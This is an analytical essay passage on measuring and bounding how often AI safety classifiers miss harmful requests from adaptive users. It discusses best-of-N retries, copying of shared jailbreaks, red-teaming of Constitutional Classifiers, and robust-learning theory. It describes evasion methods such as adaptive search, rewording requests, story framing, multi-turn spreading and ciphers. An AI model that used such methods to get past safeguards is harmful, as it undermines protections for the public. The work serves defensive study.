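For a given average, retrying helps users like Ben most when every question has the same chance of succeeding, so 63% is an upper limit for users who retry at random. A developer who knows only the average can't tell where the true figure lies between 0.1% and 63%.

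She can narrow it down by testing each question many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, did this for attacks on language models. They assume that the chance of success per try follows a beta distribution across questions, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of questions with no successful attack after N tries then shrinks roughly as N^(-a), where a depends on how many questions have a chance of success close to zero.

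With one pair of simulation values, the beta model gives an average success rate of 9% on the first try and about 74% within 100 tries. If every question had the same 9% chance on each try, the rate within 100 tries would be 99.99%. From 100 real tries per question, the paper's method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

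Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. One attack succeeded less often than another on the first try but more often by the fifteenth. A classifier that looks better in a test with one try per question may therefore be worse against users like Ben. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that test reports state the number of tries, how much the tries differed, and what the testers did after an early success.

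Jones and colleagues use a more general formula for the risk of an entire deployment. If request i has probability p_i of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 - (1 - p₁)(1 - p₂)…(1 - p_n). An evaluation typically has hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day, so at least one failure can be nearly certain even when each p_i is tiny.

Cleo uses each response to decide what to send next, so her requests depend on one another and their distribution changes as she learns. Her first request may follow D, but later ones move towards the error region, so no single distribution Q describes them all.

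Suppose, as an idealised case, that exactly one of 1,024 versions of Cleo's question gets through. Trying them in random order would take about 512 tries on average. If each response let her rule out half of the remaining versions, she would need about ten. If only one version in a million got through, random tries would take about 500,000, but Cleo would need only about 20. Making the classifier's misses 1,000 times rarer would therefore add only about ten tries. A plain refusal usually reveals much less than this, and finding out how much less requires experiments, because a bound on the miss rate under D doesn't measure it.

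Dan learns from someone else that a certain request gets through. He sends it 1,000 times, and the classifier misses it every time. Given the request he copied, his requests are i.i.d., but their distribution contains only that request. So deployed requests must be i.i.d. from D, as premise 4 requires, and not just from some distribution.

Dan needs no skill, but someone like Ben or Cleo has to succeed first. Once one of them shares a successful request, the number of misses depends mainly on how many people copy it before the company blocks it.

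### What large margins protect against

Training margins only describe a classifier's behaviour on requests like those in the training sample, so large margins don't ensure that it will still classify requests correctly after users change them. A boosted filter can have a margin above 0.5 on every training example and a margin of -1 on a harmful request unlike any of them, if every base classifier votes "harmless" on it.

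Margins do protect against some changes to a request, if the original could have come from D. When a base classifier switches from a correct to a wrong vote, the margin falls by twice that classifier's weight. A request with margin μ therefore stays blocked as long as the base classifiers that switch have a total weight below μ/2. Request A in the invented five-rule filter had a margin of 0.40, so it stays blocked if the rules that switch weigh less than 0.20 in total. The heaviest rule weighs 0.30, and if it alone switches, the margin drops to -0.20 and the request gets through. A filter with hundreds of rules gives each one less weight, but one change to the text can switch many similar rules at once.

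For a classifier with a smooth score, the distance between a request's score and the threshold plays the same role. If the score can change by at most 0.1 for each unit of change in the embedding, a request that scores 0.3 above the threshold stays blocked unless its embedding moves by at least 3 units. Theorems for restricted adversaries use limits of this kind.

Real users do not have to keep their changes small. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study in which people used conspicuous distortions to evade filters for explicit images. A user can also completely reword a harmful request and still ask for the same thing.

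### Retraining on known attacks

Companies can add successful attacks to the training sample and retrain. This is worth doing because it can remove known misses and stop Dan, but the new classifier has its own error region, and Cleo can start searching again. The added attacks are also a sample of what people sent to the old classifier, so to measure the new one's miss rate against adaptive users, the company needs attacks from people who have had the chance to work against it.

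*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) takes people's responses to a classifier into account from the start. In one example, a school learns that pupils from homes with many books do well, and uses the number of books to decide whom to admit. Parents can then improve their children's chances by buying books that nobody reads.

"Strategic Classification" models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant may then change his input at a cost. Jury wants the decision to match the correct label of the original input. Contestant gets 1 if Jury accepts him and -1 if not, minus the cost of any changes, so he makes a change only if it gets him accepted and costs less than 2.

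Suppose a safety classifier blocks requests that score 0.5 or more. Rewording a request to lower its score by 0.1 takes one unit of effort, and users will put in at most two. They can then get any harmful request through if its original score is below 0.7. A designer who expects this can lower the threshold to 0.3. Harmful requests that start at 0.5 or above then stay blocked, because getting below 0.3 would take more than two units of effort. But harmless requests that start between 0.3 and 0.5 are also blocked unless their senders reword them, so the lower threshold can cause more false alarms.

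Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding a near-optimal classifier when the cost function has a simple form, as it does here. They prove that finding one is NP-hard for general cost functions.

"Strategic Classification" tested its algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. The paper assumed that a spammer can lengthen a message at little cost, but loses revenue by leaving out the link or phone number the spam is meant to spread. When simulated spammers could change their messages in response, the algorithm was more accurate than a standard linear classifier, even if the changes were small and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

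The experiment suggests relying on features that a user can't change without giving up what he wants. For harmful requests, that means relying on what the user asks for rather than how he words it. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about classifiers in general: when people adapt, the link between superficial features and the outcome changes, so an institution does better to use features that cause the outcome.

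This approach works only if evading the classifier takes a lot of effort, and the developer has to estimate how much. Dan, who copies a request, needs almost none. Keeping the classifier secret may make evasion harder for Cleo, but Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust solution, because details can leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) likewise assumes that people who don't know the classifier will still try to improve their outcomes.

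### Whether retraining settles down

If the company keeps retraining and users keep responding, the process might eventually settle. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction in 2020 as a framework for studying when it does. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, counts adversarial attacks as a special case.

In this framework, the data distribution depends on which classifier is deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish stable classifiers from optimal ones. A classifier is stable if retraining on the data that results from its deployment gives the same classifier again. It is optimal if no other classifier, once deployed, would do better on the data that resulted. A stable classifier need not be optimal, and it can have a high miss rate. They compare stability to an echo chamber, because the developer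 never sees a reason in the data to change anything.

Retraining leads to a stable classifier if users react weakly enough. The exact condition uses three quantities:

- ε is how far the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the classifier's parameters.
- β is how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises.
- γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best parameters.

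If ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable classifier by at most ρ. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

If ρ is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. For example, a classifier might have a single parameter between -1 and 1. Retraining sets the parameter to the users' current position, and the users respond by moving to the negative of that value. If the parameter starts at 0.8, it alternates between 0.8 and -0.8 forever.

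Another method might find a stable classifier where plain retraining fails, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an efficient method is unlikely to work in every case. When ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable classifier can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm. For strategic classification, even finding a classifier that no small change would improve is hard in a similar sense. These are worst-case results, and the problem may be easier for a particular classifier and its users.

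Safety classifiers fit the theorem poorly in any case. It requires a loss with a single lowest point and a minimum amount of curvature everywhere, and neural network losses generally don't meet this condition. It also requires users to react gradually. When a small patch blocks the request Dan was copying, he may switch to a completely different one. A tiny change in the classifier then causes a large change in the data, which makes ε very large.

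### When attackers are few

Adaptive users have little effect on a classifier's overall error rate, because most users never try to get past it. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day and its classifier makes 1,000 errors, nearly all of them false alarms. If adaptive users then send 100 harmful requests and all of them get through, the overall error rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

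The miss rate changes far more. If the classifier blocks all 100 harmful requests from other users but misses the 100 from adaptive users, the miss rate rises from zero to 50%. The misses also produce 100 harmful answers, and Jones and colleagues point out that for the most serious risks a single failure can be catastrophic.

The inequality for small groups gives no useful bound here. Adaptive users send 0.01% of the traffic, so w is 10,000, and the bound on their error rate is 10,000 times 0.1%, or 1,000%. The company would also be unlikely to notice the change by checking a random sample of its traffic, because the expected number of errors in 10,000 requests would rise only from ten to eleven.

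## Measured errors on unfamiliar and adversarial requests

A bound on the error rate under D does not cover requests from people who adapt to the classifier, so AI companies pay red-teamers to attack their classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an early large test at Anthropic. They trained classifiers on examples a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier read the request and another read the reply as the guarded model produced it.

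An estimated 183 of the 405 people invited to attack a prototype took an active part, spending about 4,720 hours on it. They were offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports showed a method that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. One report seemed to, but a software fault had let text through after the classifier flagged it.

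The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to deploy. Sharma and colleagues then built a system that needed less compute and used a different constitution, which covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a net increase of about 19 refusals. The 4,720 hours of attacks were on the prototype, not on this later system.

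In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, 339 people got past at least one question, with more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours between them. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, so a five-day test would have found no complete break. Four people got past all eight in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

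The attackers benefited because an automatic grader immediately showed whether an answer was detailed enough and because Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

The first system judged requests and replies separately, and attackers found exchanges in which neither half looked harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it in stages with the system they published in January 2026, which scores each reply together with the request. A linear probe on the main model's activations monitors every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is

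0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the system used about one-fortieth as much compute as a single fine-tuned classifier that read every exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow run, in which the system scored real requests but its decisions did not reach users, so the test could not measure how users would react to refusals. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

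When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the original system on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of requests, so the 0.05% is a drop of about a third. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop because it compares the 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%. That older figure was a percentage-point increase over an unguarded model, measured on a small sample and with a different constitution.

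| System | Red-team queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The refusal rates show a shift in distribution even without attackers. At their thresholds, the first two systems each refused 0.1% of requests on WildChat, but on production traffic one refused nearly twice as often as the other.

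A serious vulnerability, which the paper calls "high-risk", is an attack that gets at least six of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The final system had the lowest rate of these, but only one was found in it, which is weak evidence that it is harder to break. If the old and final systems were equally easy to break, and every query had the same small, independent chance of revealing a vulnerability, the final system would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems about 15% of the time.

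Cunningham and colleagues also changed the campaign for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000, and giving participants sample questions with the grading criteria.

### Why one in 198,000 is not a miss rate

A vulnerability is, by definition, a method of attack that produces at least six harmful answers. A method that gets only five questions answered isn't counted, although the classifier missed all five. Dividing one vulnerability by 198,000 queries, which gives 0.0005%, therefore understates the miss rate.

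In another test in the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues ran their best probe, without the second classifier, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. About 1.4% were successful attacks that the probe missed, nearly 2,800 times the share of one in 198,000. The final system should do better than the probe alone, but most of a gap that size must exist because the two figures measure different things.

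The number of queries is also a poor denominator. It includes every query from any participant who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so it counts harmless test messages too. The participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours, averaging one query every 32 seconds. At that pace, many queries were probably small variations on earlier ones, and adaptive attempts are not independent trials anyway.

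The universal jailbreak rate in the week-long public test depends on which participants are included. Anthropic counted 300,000 chats, excluding those from participants who hadn't passed a single question. Including them brings the total to more than 800,000. The one universal jailbreak therefore represents a rate of either one in 300,000 chats or one in more than 800,000.

The number of vulnerabilities found also depends on who tests the system. Participants in the bounty programme found five in the two-stage system without a probe, but no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would have overstated the system's strength.

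### Refusals and false alarms

Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct because the queries were harmful.

A system's low refusal rate limits its false-alarm rate but does not show how many harmful queries it misses. Suppose a system receives a million queries, of which 100 are harmful, and refuses 500. If it catches all 100 harmful queries, the other 400 refusals are false alarms, a rate of 0.04%. If it catches none, all 500 are false alarms, a rate of 0.05%. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, but the miss rate is 0% in the first and 100% in the second.

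An average false-alarm rate can also hide much higher rates for some groups of users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions.

### Hours to discovery

Testers can instead report how long it took to find an attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covered by UKTN (2025), compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one on the later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

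The effort needed to get past a model's safeguards is a more useful measure than the number of queries, because most attackers will give up at some point. That effort depends on the request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that it took about five hours for biological requests to one model and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Progress over time is also uneven. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

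Search time can be misleading if it counts only successful searches. The person who found the one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's final system reported spending 30 hours on it, but all participants together spent 1,736 hours, including those who found nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also note that no other system lasted 30 hours before its first vulnerability was found. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong.

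The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

### From effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn hours into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. This one concerns novices who would need weeks of help from an AI model to cause large-scale harm.

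The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get them answered, and the developer plots the number of answers each person has obtained against the time they spent evading the safeguards. A separate test estimates how much time an attacker would lose to account bans. The developer combines the results to calculate how much time the safeguards add to a harmful project.

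Threat experts supply the other inputs: the number of attempts per year, a; the average damage from a successful attempt, D; the distribution f(t) of the time people are willing to spend; and the probability p(t) that an attempt succeeds after time t. The expected yearly damage is then

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this once with no AI model available and once with the guarded model. The difference is the risk that the model adds. (The printed formula for the no-model case contains the success curve for an unguarded model, apparently a misprint.)

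Safeguards enter through p(t). If a project takes time t with an unguarded model and evading the safeguards adds time E, then

p_guarded(t + E) = p_unguarded(t).

In an invented example with 100 attempts a year, half the people give up after 30 days and half after 90. Evading the safeguards takes two days for every day of useful work, so people achieve as much in 90 days with the guarded model as in 30 days with the unguarded one.

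| | Success within 30 days | Success within 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55 |
| Unguarded model | 2% | 10% | 6.00 |
| Guarded model | 0.3% | 2% | 1.15 |

The unguarded model adds 5.45 expected successes a year, and the guarded model adds 0.60. The calculation does not use the classifier's miss rate. It depends on how long it takes to get enough useful answers.

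If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, E falls to almost zero and the guarded row matches the unguarded one. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue after release, including searches for attacks that others are sharing or selling. Their hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that the risk is on course to exceed the limit. In one simulation with example values, the risk passed the limit three months after the safeguards failed completely. A month would be far too slow for harms that take only a few days to carry out.

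The company's original argument depended on deployed requests coming from D. This safety case instead requires that the test requests represent what attackers want and that the red-teamers are, on average, more competent than the attackers. Those premises are easier to believe when the attackers are novices, but they rest mainly on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose conservative values.

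### Public benchmarks and new prompts

Red-teaming takes months, so developers often compare classifiers by their scores on public collections of prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested whether these scores carry over to new prompts. It evaluated ten guardrail models, which are safety classifiers anyone can download, on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them written for the study.

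Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young calls it the best at generalising.

The prompts in the paper's table of sources add up to 1,545, not 1,445, and the extra 100 are all in the column of harmless prompts. The other results fit 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. On those counts, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 7% of the new ones (10 of 145).

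This difference lowers the new-prompt accuracy of any model that does better on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. The reported accuracies give only a rough range for the number of harmful prompts each model caught, because the paper does not report how each model did on the ten new harmless prompts.

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
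| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard became much worse at detecting harmful prompts, catching about nine in ten of the public ones but only about a third of the new ones. LlamaGuard's apparent fall of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also barely changed, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts, so its detection rate had little room to fall.

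Even the rate of missed harmful prompts is hard to interpret. Young reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts. Most of its other errors were apparently replies that the scoring program could not read as a verdict. The model wrote a substantive reply instead of a classification in 11.1% of cases, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. Whether such a reply counts as a miss depends on what the surrounding software does with it.

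Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training but says the data cannot prove it. The new prompts were also harder, because most hid their purpose while the public ones stated it openly. Some may not have been clearly harmful. A security trainer might well ask one of the printed examples, a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. The result is good evidence that a classifier can score well on public prompts and worse on new ones, but 145 prompts written by the study's author are not a basis for estimating how often Qwen3Guard misses requests from real attackers.

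### Leaving out whole categories

A developer can test for this weakness without waiting for new attacks by leaving a whole category of requests out of training and testing on it. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) compared this method with the usual random split for safety routers, which select one of several models to answer a request. They used 393 harmful requests in seven categories and the responses of 44 models.

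Their router predicts from a request's text how likely each model is to give a harmful answer. They measured its predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. The router scored 0.856 when they split the requests at random and 0.651 when they left the test categories out of training. The random split put the same categories in training and test, so the router could do better by learning which categories were dangerous.

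Evaluators usually compare a router with the best single model, and some use the test results to choose that model. Choosing it this way lowered the single model's rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points with random splits, and by 4.5 to 11.3 points when whole categories were left out. The larger reduction was enough to make a router look worse than any choice its developer could really have made. Compared with a single model chosen on training data, the router was slightly better on average, mostly because it had converged on one good model.

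The size of this effect varies widely. Only three of the seven datasets Bhatti and Vaddina examined met their preregistered test. On the main dataset with pairs of models, removing the copyright requests cut the difference between the two kinds of split from 4.1 points to 1.1. Their figures are for routers and do not carry over to classifiers that block requests, but the same kind of test works for both.

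Splitting by category is especially important if different threats need different rules. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected 32,460 human-labelled examples in 15 unsafe categories. They found that a single guardrail model has difficulty learning the boundaries of all 15 at once. Their system for sending requests to specialised guardrails did better on data from outside its training domains.

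The probes for Gemini also have uneven error rates within a single field, cyber-attacks. At a fixed threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 2.4% of attacks built with publicly known jailbreaks, 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Miss rates for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash varied less, from 6.1% to 20.7%.

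Developers can often fix a weakness once they know about it. Another of the probes, trained on short prompts, missed 87.9% of attacks in very long ones. Adding long prompts to the training sample cut the miss rate to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues report no comparable gain against adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that stopping these attacks is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

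## Guarantees that replace the i.i.d. assumption

Adding known attacks to the training sample gives a developer no guarantee about the next attack. Learning theorists have proved guarantees for requests that do not follow D, but each guarantee replaces i.i.d. with another assumption. Some assume a limit on how far users can change a request, and others require the true label of every past request. A developer can use such a guarantee only if it can make the new assumption true.

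### A user distribution close to D

Domain adaptation is the study of classifiers that train on one distribution and work on another. Total variation distance is a crude tool for this, because most of the sets of requests that it compares have nothing to do with the classifier. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that considers only the sets on which two classifiers from the developer's class H disagree. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) writes it as

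error rate of h under Q ≤ error rate of h under D + d(D, Q) + λ.

- d(D, Q) is the divergence. For any two classifiers in H, compare how often they disagree under D with how often they disagree under Q. The divergence is the largest difference for any pair.
- λ is the lowest total of the two error rates, under D and under Q, that any single classifier in H can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Under Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most d(D, Q) higher under Q than under D, and under D they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these probabilities gives the bound. If h has an error rate of 0.1% under D, the divergence is 2% and λ is 0.5%, then the error rate of h under Q is at most 2.6%.

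A developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled requests, which are plentiful. But according to *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), the divergence is hard to compute, so researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Klivans, Patel and colleagues report in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) that computing it exactly can take exponential time even for linear classifiers. Developers also cannot estimate λ from unlabelled requests, and *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) warns that adaptation is hopeless when λ is large.

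The bound is useful for a new group of customers whose requests resemble D. It doesn't help against Dan, who copies a request that h is known to miss. If h* classifies that request correctly, h and h* disagree on everything Dan sends but on almost nothing from D. The divergence is then close to 1, so the bound is close to 100%.

**Importance weighting** needs more information and gives a more precise answer. Suppose the developer knows the ratio w(x) = Q(x)/D(x) for every request. She adds up w(x) for the requests in her held-out sample from D that the classifier gets wrong, then divides by the sample size. The expected value of the result is the error rate under Q.

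The security firm's employees ask only security questions, which make up 5% of D, so the ratio is 20 for those questions and zero for all others. If the classifier gets two security questions wrong in a held-out sample of 10,000 requests, the estimated error rate is 2 × 20/10,000 = 0.4%. Only about 500 requests in the sample have a nonzero ratio, so the 95% upper limit is about 1.3%.

This method requires that D can produce any request that Q can. An adaptive user can send requests that D never produces, and the ratio for that user's other requests is unknown. Even for ordinary users, estimated ratios often fail, as the next section explains.

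### Small changes to each request

Other theorems cover an adversary who can change each request, but only slightly. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) assumes that every deployed request starts as a draw x from D, and that the adversary may then replace x with any member of N(x), a set of nearby inputs. The classifier counts as correct only if it gives the right answer on all of N(x).

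Cullina and colleagues build the adversary into the classifier. For each classifier h, they define a corrupted version. It gives h's answer if h answers the same way on all of N(x), and otherwise gives a special answer that always counts as wrong. The corrupted version without an adversary makes exactly as many errors as h makes with one, so the usual theory applies to it. The adversarial VC dimension is the VC dimension of the corrupted class. To get within ε of the best error rate that any classifier in the class can achieve against this adversary, a learner needs at most

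C·( d·log(d/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

examples, where d is the adversarial VC dimension and C is an unspecified constant.

If an adversary can move each input only a limited distance, linear classifiers in n dimensions have an adversarial VC dimension of n + 1, the same as their ordinary VC dimension. A linear filter on a 384-dimensional embedding therefore has an adversarial VC dimension of 385.

1. A linear classifier with weights a and cut-off b is right on x after every change of length up to r exactly when y·(a·x - b) is greater than r‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of a.
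2. Take any n + 2 labelled points. The equations Σ z_i·y_i·x_i = 0 and Σ z_i·y_i = 0 put n + 1 conditions on n + 2 unknown numbers z_i, so they have a solution in which some z_i is not zero. Choose its sign so that Σ z_i is at least zero.
3. For every classifier, Σ z_i·( y_i·(a·x_i - b) - r‖a‖ ) then equals -r‖a‖·Σ z_i, which is at most zero.
4. Suppose some classifier were right, after every change, on exactly the points with positive z_i. No term of the sum would be negative and at least one would be positive, which contradicts step 3. So no n + 2 points allow every pattern of right and wrong answers.

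The adversary therefore doesn't increase the VC bound on the number of examples. But it can greatly increase the best classifier's error rate, and the theorem only guarantees an error rate close to that.

Cullina and colleagues construct classes whose adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily larger or smaller than their standard VC dimension. In *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Qi and Wilder (2019) found that the same upper bound applies to both dimensions for networks of simple on-off units. In *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser (2023) proves that every class with a finite VC dimension can be learned robustly, although the learner must sometimes choose a classifier from outside the class.

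These results assume that a changed input keeps its original label. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, studies a stricter definition that judges the changed input by its own true label. Under that definition, no non-trivial class can be learned robustly for every distribution, even if the adversary can change only one bit. This is because the distribution may never produce the inputs one bit away from its usual ones, so the training sample gives no information about their labels.

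Gourdeau also considers a learner who can ask whether her classifier is right on everything within a certain distance of a training example, and who gets a counterexample if it is not. A perfect red-teamer could answer such questions. Robust learning becomes possible for every distribution if that distance covers the adversary's full range, but remains impossible for many classes if it covers any less.

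Rewording a harmful request can change most of its words. The request "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" becomes harmless if "neighbour's" is changed to "own". "Next door is empty this week. How would a locksmith get in without a key?" seeks the same help as the original but shares only the words "how" and "door" with it. Measured by the number of changed words, the harmless request is much closer to the original than the harmful rewording is.

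If N(x) is large enough to include the rewording, it also includes the harmless request. The classifier then has to block that text when it comes from a harmful original and allow it when it comes from a harmless one. No classifier can do both, so even the best one has a high error rate against this adversary.

Distances between embeddings follow meaning more closely, but a user can still turn a request into a story, spread it over several turns or write it in a cipher. The developer would need a proven limit on how far any of these disguises can move the embedding. Under Cullina and colleagues' definition, she could also choose N(x) to be the set of all texts that ask for the same thing as x. But she couldn't list that set or find the text in it on which the classifier does worst, and nobody knows the resulting adversarial VC dimension.

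### Arbitrary requests and the right to abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues put no limit on how users change their requests, but they let the classifier abstain and give the algorithm a batch of unlabelled requests before it selects which ones to classify.

Without abstention, no useful guarantee is possible. Suppose D always produces the same request. The training sample then gives no information about any other request, so any label a classifier gives to a new one may be wrong. A fixed rule for when to abstain isn't enough either, because a user can repeat any error it lets through. The algorithm has to decide when to abstain based on the requests users actually send.

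Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled examples from D and n unlabelled requests, and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a classifier c that agrees with h on every labelled example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch, counting only requests not yet rejected.
3. If there is such a c, reject every request on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.
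4. If there is none, stop and use h on the remaining requests.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The guarantee assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the class. The true rule agrees with h on all the labelled examples, so if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch after the rejections, the true rule would qualify as c and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a labelled example, so by an ordinary generalisation argument it rarely rejects new requests from D.

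With probability at least 1 - δ, both the share of the batch that the classifier gets wrong and the share of unmodified requests from D that it rejects are at most

ε = √( (2d/n)·log₂(2n) ) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ),

where d is the VC dimension of the whole class, not of a filter's base classifiers. This holds even if the adversary knows h, the training sample and the algorithm. Here are the values for δ = 0.05.

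| Class | 100,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled | 10 million of each |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension 10 | 5.9% | 0.70% |
| Linear filter on 384 numbers (d = 385) | 36.8% | 4.3% |

When Q equals D, the error rate shrinks roughly as d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when Q is arbitrary, the slower rate √(d/n) is unavoidable for some classes, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

In one test, they trained a classifier on handwritten letters and filled the test set with copies of examples it got wrong. In another, they trained it on lower-case letters and mixed capitals into the test set. In its simplest form, a variant of Rejectron that needs no training labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were adversarial examples or capitals.

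Rejectron could stop Dan if his copies made up a large enough share of the batch, but a few attackers in ordinary traffic would get through. If a batch of ten million requests contains 1,000 attacks, they make up 0.01% of it, so all of them can get through without exceeding an error limit of 4.3%. The company could run the algorithm only on suspicious accounts, but the smaller of the two samples limits the accuracy, so a small batch gives a weak guarantee.

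Rejectron also needs a batch of requests, but a chat service must decide on each request within moments. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such an algorithm daily and flagging requests afterwards, which can stop repeated misses but not the first ones. They also prove that if the best rule in the class disagrees with a share η of the labels, no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and rejections much below √η. If 2% of the labels are wrong, √η is about 14%, ignoring constants. If the company blocks everything that Rejectron rejects, harmless requests on a new subject may all become false alarms.

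**Rejecting the whole batch.** In 2024 Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan introduced testable learning with distribution shift, in which the algorithm accepts or rejects the whole batch of requests. If it accepts, its classifier must have an error rate of at most ε under Q. If Q equals D, it must accept. It must meet both conditions with probability at least 1 - δ.

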